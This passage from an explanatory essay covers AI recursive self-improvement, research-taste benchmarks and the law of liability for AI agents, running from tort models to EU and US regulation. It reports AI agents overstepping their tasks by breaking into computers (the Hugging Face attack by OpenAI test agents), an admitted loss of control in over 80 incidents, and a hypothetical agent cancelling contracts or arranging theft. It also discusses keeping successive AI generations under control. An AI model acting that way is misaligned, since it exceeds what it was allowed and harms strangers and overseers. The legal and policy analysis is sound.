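Even so, an explosion doesn't follow from this alone. Suppose the first new design takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total then stays under 24 months, however many designs there are. But if each design also needs three months of experiments that greater intelligence can't shorten, ten designs take about 54 months, and no design can take less than three. Improvements may also become harder to find. Good's argument needs the further premise that AI can overcome limits like these.

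In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured whether AI can get more out of each experiment. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The tested model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while the same separate AI wrote the code in every run. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. At least two of 24 human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the researchers compared the models with the best human attempt.

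The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If these results carried over to full-scale research, they would cut the three months of experiments in the example to about 1.3 months.

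There are good reasons to be cautious about that. The quality of the models' final results is not improving any faster, and still doubles only about every 14.6 months. Real research problems also rarely come with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

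They also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions, and found none with a major component that didn't already exist in published research. None of the experts' submissions had one either, so if the models only recombined what people had already invented, the experts did too on these tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn gave every model its problem, so they didn't test whether AI can choose a good one. Other tests suggest that AI is weaker at this. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues compared AI proposals with research that people later published. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published research but were far behind in their concrete approaches.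 *rTaste* (2026), a study of agents that choose what to test, cites findings that research agents are also poor at judging when they have enough evidence.

So AI is beginning to remove one limit on Good's process, the cost of experiments, but people still seem better at deciding what to work on. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that better research judgement alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on small, tidy problems will carry over to the largest AI projects.

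Faster self-improvement would leave people less time to block any of the three routes, though it isn't a catastrophe in itself. It would also make Good's condition about docility harder to meet, because every new generation would have to stay under control. In Aguirre's analogy, the fern charms a six-year-old into looking after it, the child writes instructions for a slightly older one, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each handover may seem to work, but the company does what the fern wants only if the people running it happen to care about ferns.

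Unlike the fern, people can inspect each handover, but they would increasingly need AI's help to do it. AI isn't yet good at a related kind of judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher and 50 per cent for guessing.

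## Who is liable, and what the law regulates

AI agents have already deleted records and broken into companies' computers, and somebody has to pay for the damage. A court can treat an AI system as a tool, a product or something like an employee, and a different party is liable in each case.

### One cancelled contract

Suppose a hospital's purchasing manager tells an AI agent to cut costs by 5 per cent. The agent can read the hospital's contracts and send email from the purchasing office's account. It finds a cheaper source of dialysis filters and cancels the contract with the current supplier, but the new filters arrive three weeks late. The hospital spends an extra €200,000 on emergency stock, and a patient who misses several treatments falls seriously ill. One company built the agent, using another company's language model.

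If the agent is a tool, the user is responsible, as a carpenter is for a hole in the wrong place. That is fair when the user chose the harmful act or could have foreseen it. The manager chose only a goal and never saw the email cancelling the contract. A court might still find the hospital careless for letting an agent cancel medical supplies without approval. But if the agent had handled five hundred contracts without a mistake, trusting it with one more might have been reasonable. The patient would then have no claim against the hospital and, if AI is only a tool, no claim against anyone else.

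If the agent is a product, its maker is responsible for defects, as a drill's manufacturer is for bad wiring. This assumes that the maker could have made the product safer before selling it, and that there is a standard to judge it by. The manager told the agent to cut costs and it did, so its maker could argue that it worked. The patient's lawyer would reply that a purchasing agent for hospitals ought to check that replacements are on the way. That argument would be harder to make about a general assistant, which has no intended use to set the standard.

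The third model comes from employment. An employer generally has to compensate people whom its employees injure through carelessness at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Applied to AI, this model would require the hospital to compensate the patient if a competent purchasing officer would not have cancelled the contract before securing the new filters. The patient wouldn't have to show that the manager was careless or find a fault in the software.

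| The agent is treated as | Who compensates the patient | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The hospital, if it used the agent carelessly | The user chose or could foresee the cancellation |
| A product | The maker, if the agent was defective | The maker could have made it safer before selling it |
| An employee | The hospital, if a person who did the same would have been negligent | Whoever delegates work can supervise it |

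Employers can sometimes avoid paying damages by showing that an employee was acting for private reasons, as when a driver crashes the company van on a family holiday. This exception makes little sense for AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went far outside their task, but only to pass OpenAI's test. If the hospital's agent had broken into the supplier's computers to delete the contract, it would also have been trying to cut the hospital's costs.

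A more serious weakness of the employee comparison is that the hospital can't retrain the language model the way an employer can retrain a careless clerk. If the hospital always pays, the model's developer has less reason to improve it, unless customers are powerful enough to demand compensation in their contracts.

Courts can apply more than one model to the same case. A patient injured by a surgeon's carelessness and a faulty scalpel can sue both the hospital and the scalpel's maker. But under all three models, the hospital will probably have to bear its own €200,000 loss unless its contract with the agent's maker provides otherwise.

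### Judging an agent that has no intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, combine parts of all three models. They start from the premise that legal responsibility often depends on intent. For example, an American politician who sues a newspaper for defamation must show that it knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A chatbot that invents a list of crimes has no intentions, so a company that used one in place of a writer might escape liability.

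Ayres and Balkin propose judging what an AI system does against a standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done. They argue that courts ask about intention largely to protect human freedom, since people who fear lawsuits over honest mistakes may stop speaking, and that an AI program has no such freedom to protect.

The program itself never pays damages. In the hospital case, the hospital would be liable for what the agent did on its behalf and for any failure to supervise it. The companies that designed and trained the agent could be liable if they did so carelessly. The new supply contract would also bind the hospital, even though nobody there had read it. A Connecticut statute already recognises contracts that two computer programs make without any person reviewing the terms. Ayres and Balkin's general principle is that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not reduce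 the care anyone owes to others.

Their approach keeps the law focused on people, but it works less well where nobody was careless. If reasonable precautions can't yet make an agent reliable, a company could take them all and still owe nothing to a stranger the agent injures. The reasonable-person standard may also become too low. An agent that makes half as many mistakes as a good purchasing officer could meet it every time, even if a cheap safeguard would have prevented most of its remaining mistakes. Courts would then do better to compare agents with other agents.

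People also disagree about whether warning users should protect an AI company from liability. ChatGPT once wrongly told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT makes errors. Ayres and Balkin had argued that a warning should not excuse a careless design.

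### Crimes with no criminal

Criminal law is harder to adapt, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, examines agents that hire people through online marketplaces to do physical work for them. RentAHuman is one such marketplace, and in February 2026 an agent used it to look for someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

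The hospital's agent could hire a courier to collect filters from a supplier's warehouse with a forged order. The courier would think it was an ordinary delivery, and the manager wouldn't know about it. The agent would have planned the theft, but in law it can't have a guilty mind, so possibly no one would be guilty of the theft. Krook calls such cases a "responsibility gap", a term from the philosopher Andreas Matthias.

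Krook rejects the view that AI is a mere tool whose harm depends on the user, because an agent acts. But he finds it impractical to hold the agent responsible. He proposes making users and hired workers criminally liable for risks that are common knowledge, even if they meant no harm. He would also create separate offences for people who deliberately bypass an AI system's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability for harm to the public.

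The offence of bypassing safeguards is the easiest to justify, since it punishes a deliberate act. Convicting a courier who delivered in good faith is much harder to justify. The supplier mainly needs its filters or its money back, and the civil rules that Ayres and Balkin describe can provide that without convicting anyone.

Some writers would close the gap by making AI agents legal persons, as companies are. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts can assign an agent's conduct to people or firms without giving the agent any legal status. Shruti Rajagopalan makes a historical case for the same conclusion in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders whom a court could question, punish and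 replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder, and making it a legal person wouldn't create one.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would rather have developers design agents to obey the law from the start. An agent built this way should refuse to forge the order. It could still cancel the supply contract, because cancelling is legal even though it could hurt a patient.

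### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), puts software under the same liability rules as power tools. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, while older products remain under a 1985 directive. Injured people don't have to prove that the maker was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

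The sick patient could sue the company that built the agent under these rules. If a defect in the language model made the agent defective, the patient could also sue the model's developer. The developer would escape liability if it proved that the fault lay in the agent's design, for example because the builder had not required a person to approve each cancellation. Carelessness by the hospital would not reduce what either company owed the patient.

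Few patients could work out what went wrong inside a language model, so once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

The hospital could not use the directive to recover its €200,000. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used for work. If the hospital had developed the agent itself, it would count as the manufacturer and the patient could sue it under the same rules.

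Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They cannot use that defence for software defects while they still control the updates. A drill company has little control over a drill after selling it, but an AI company may change an agent every few weeks, so it makes sense for the AI company to stay responsible for longer.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. It would have made it easier for companies as well as individuals to show that somebody's fault had led an AI system to cause damage. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The patient's claim that the hospital used the agent carelessly therefore still depends on national law.

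### Products and nuisances in American courts

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to its chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that it provided a service and that the chatbots' words were protected speech.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas it expressed. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. She also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and helped build it into the app.

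The ruling has limited force because a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Character.AI later settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective (Stan 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI was still arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, and it also argued that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. Such arguments will be harder to make about agents, since an agent that cancels a contract or breaks into a server does more than express an idea.

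California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns agents that no customer was using. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta also alleges that the company misled the public about its precautions. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had disclosed only 27. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes the company's reply that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

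The product model fits this case poorly because the AI models were experimental. Under the European directive, a manufacturer isn't liable if it shows that it never put the product on the market or into service. The employee model fits better, since OpenAI gave the agents their task. Bonta relied instead on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that many people share. Under public nuisance law, OpenAI's testing would be like a factory whose fumes drift over a town. The court can decide whether OpenAI's way of running its business endangers the public without deciding what kind of thing an AI agent is.

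The penalties may not matter much. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI could easily afford. The court might instead count every customer the company misled, which would make the total far larger. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

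Senators from both parties want to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Kapoor and Narayanan, who consider AI a normal technology, also think companies should be liable for what their agents do, so people who share their view don't have to oppose such rules.

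### The electric motor

Liability mostly applies after damage has occurred, but governments can also set rules in advance. People disagree about whether those rules should cover particular uses of AI or the technology itself.

This argument became heated in 2024 over a California bill, SB 1047. In its final form, it would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

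Andrew Ng, co-founder of the online education company Coursera, argued against the bill in Time. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He wrote that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor, and that no motor maker can guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with its product. He concluded that lawmakers should target harmful applications of AI, such as fake pornography of real people. A longer version of the argument, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, credits Narayanan and Kapoor with the idea that safety is a property of applications.

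SB 1047 did not require the guarantee that Ng described. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that a developer would have been liable only if its own failure to take reasonable care had caused or materially enabled a disaster. If a criminal could have done the same damage by other means, the developer would not have been responsible. This answers the charge that the bill punished companies for all misuse, although it would still have been unclear what counts as reasonable care for a new technology.

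Ng's comparison also leaves out who makes the finished device. A cook can't use a motor until another company builds it into a blender, and that company can test the blender and fit a guard. OpenAI both makes the model and sells ChatGPT, so a customer who asks for a computer virus is dealing directly with the model's developer. Even a motor maker may have to pay if its faulty motor catches fire in a well-designed blender, just as the European directive makes a language model's developer liable for a defective component.

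Unlike a motor, an AI agent can decide to do something its user didn't ask for. An early version of SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, listed among its critical harms at least $500 million of damage by a model that acted autonomously in a way "that would be criminal if done by a human". Motors don't need such a rule, but regulating the user's application does little when an agent attacks a company the user has never heard of.

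Ng's argument is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download. Their developers supply something like a motor, because others turn the model into products and the developer can't monitor or recall the copies. But the developers can't rely on the companies that build those products to add safeguards, since a criminal can use the model directly.

### Aircraft, computers and companies

Both sides of the dispute over whether to regulate AI's development or only its use compare AI to other technologies. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for Andreessen's investment firm, Perault (2025) points out that no single law regulates how companies build computers, but people who commit crimes with them are still liable. Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, defended the bill in 2024 by pointing out that liability for serious harm is normal for cars,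 planes and medicine. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, asks British readers to imagine a plane whose engineers gave it a one-in-five chance of crashing, and argues that nobody would be content to regulate only how airlines flew it.

AI is more like an aircraft when most of the danger comes from its design, as when a model attacks strangers after somebody gives it an ordinary task. It is more like a computer when most of the danger comes from what a user decides to do. If someone uses a chatbot to write fake reviews, for example, that is a reason to regulate how people use chatbots.

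Rules for models have to define which models they cover, which is difficult in practice. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why a threshold based on training compute is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model, in September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed. It almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it did better at mathematics and programming than many much larger models. Models like it also improve when given more computing time to answer, which a limit on training doesn't take into account.

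Even measuring the computation is difficult. Training runs often fail and restart, so regulators would have to decide whether to count the repeated work. If one model learns from text that another produces, they would also have to decide which model's total includes the computation used to produce that text. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that such questions can be answered, but different states might answer them differently, and companies could arrange their work to stay just under the limit.

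They don't think regulating how AI is used solves the problem either, because complying with rules for each use can be even more expensive and can discourage people from using AI at all. Instead, they would regulate the few large companies that build the most powerful systems, much as governments regulate banks and insurers. Annual spending on AI research could determine which companies were covered. Regulators could then examine everything a company did, including how it protected its secrets and ran its tests.

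The attack on Hugging Face supports this proposal, because OpenAI had not yet released the model. Rules for large companies could miss a small company that found a cheap way to build something dangerous, but Ball and Ramakrishnan don't suggest that these be the only rules.

### What current statutes cover

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, regulates both uses of AI and the models themselves. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for others that lawmakers consider high-risk, such as choosing job applicants. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must normally also test the model for large-scale dangers, work to reduce them and report serious incidents.

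Neither of these two sets of rules would cover the harm caused by the hospital's agent. Cancelling supply contracts is not on the list of high-risk uses, and the model developer's duties would concern dangers much larger than a late delivery of filters. The patient would have to rely mainly on liability law, which doesn't require anyone to have predicted the harmful use.

In 2025, California passed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Center for Data Innovation explains that its strictest rules apply only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more. A wealthy laboratory with nothing to sell yet could therefore escape those rules, however powerful its model.

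SB 53 requires these large developers to publish their approach to managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers must also issue a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect employees who report serious dangers. To overcome opposition, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

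California doesn't tell developers how safe their models must be. In its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that developers only had to explain whether and how they dealt with catastrophic risks. A company could comply by publishing a weak plan. But a court can compare the company's conduct with its published plan, and in his case against OpenAI, Bonta argues in part that the company didn't follow its own policies.

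### Which machine the proposals have in mind

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei suggested much stronger federal rules. Leading AI companies would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a company that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

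Outside testing is normal for aircraft and medicines, and examiners already work inside large banks. The power to block training goes further, because it regulates building a model as a danger in itself. Nuclear reactors are a closer precedent than power tools, since a company needs permission before it starts building a reactor. Such a power makes sense if a model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's did in July, though better isolation might have been enough to prevent the damage in that case.

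No rule for ordinary tools resembles the waiting period. Henry Maudslay, for example, didn't have to wait three months before using his new lathe to build another. Amodei's rule assumes that AI may soon do much of the work of designing its successors, and it gives people time to examine one model before it helps design the next. Nobody has established how quickly people can find a model's hidden faults, so we don't know whether 60 to 90 days is long enough.

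David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Amodei runs a leading AI company, and large companies can usually afford expensive requirements more easily than small ones. That is a reason to write the rules carefully and exempt small developers, but it doesn't show that the dangers are imaginary.

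Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord's title does not single out AI that is unlike any tool.

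In practice, the accord treats AI companies like businesses that need their accounts checked. It is based on the assumption that the main danger is poor management, and it doesn't give the government power to block a model. An auditor might well have noticed that OpenAI had failed to keep its test agents apart. But the accord is voluntary, like the table-saw standard that never required a blade-stopping device. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who are supposed to check them.
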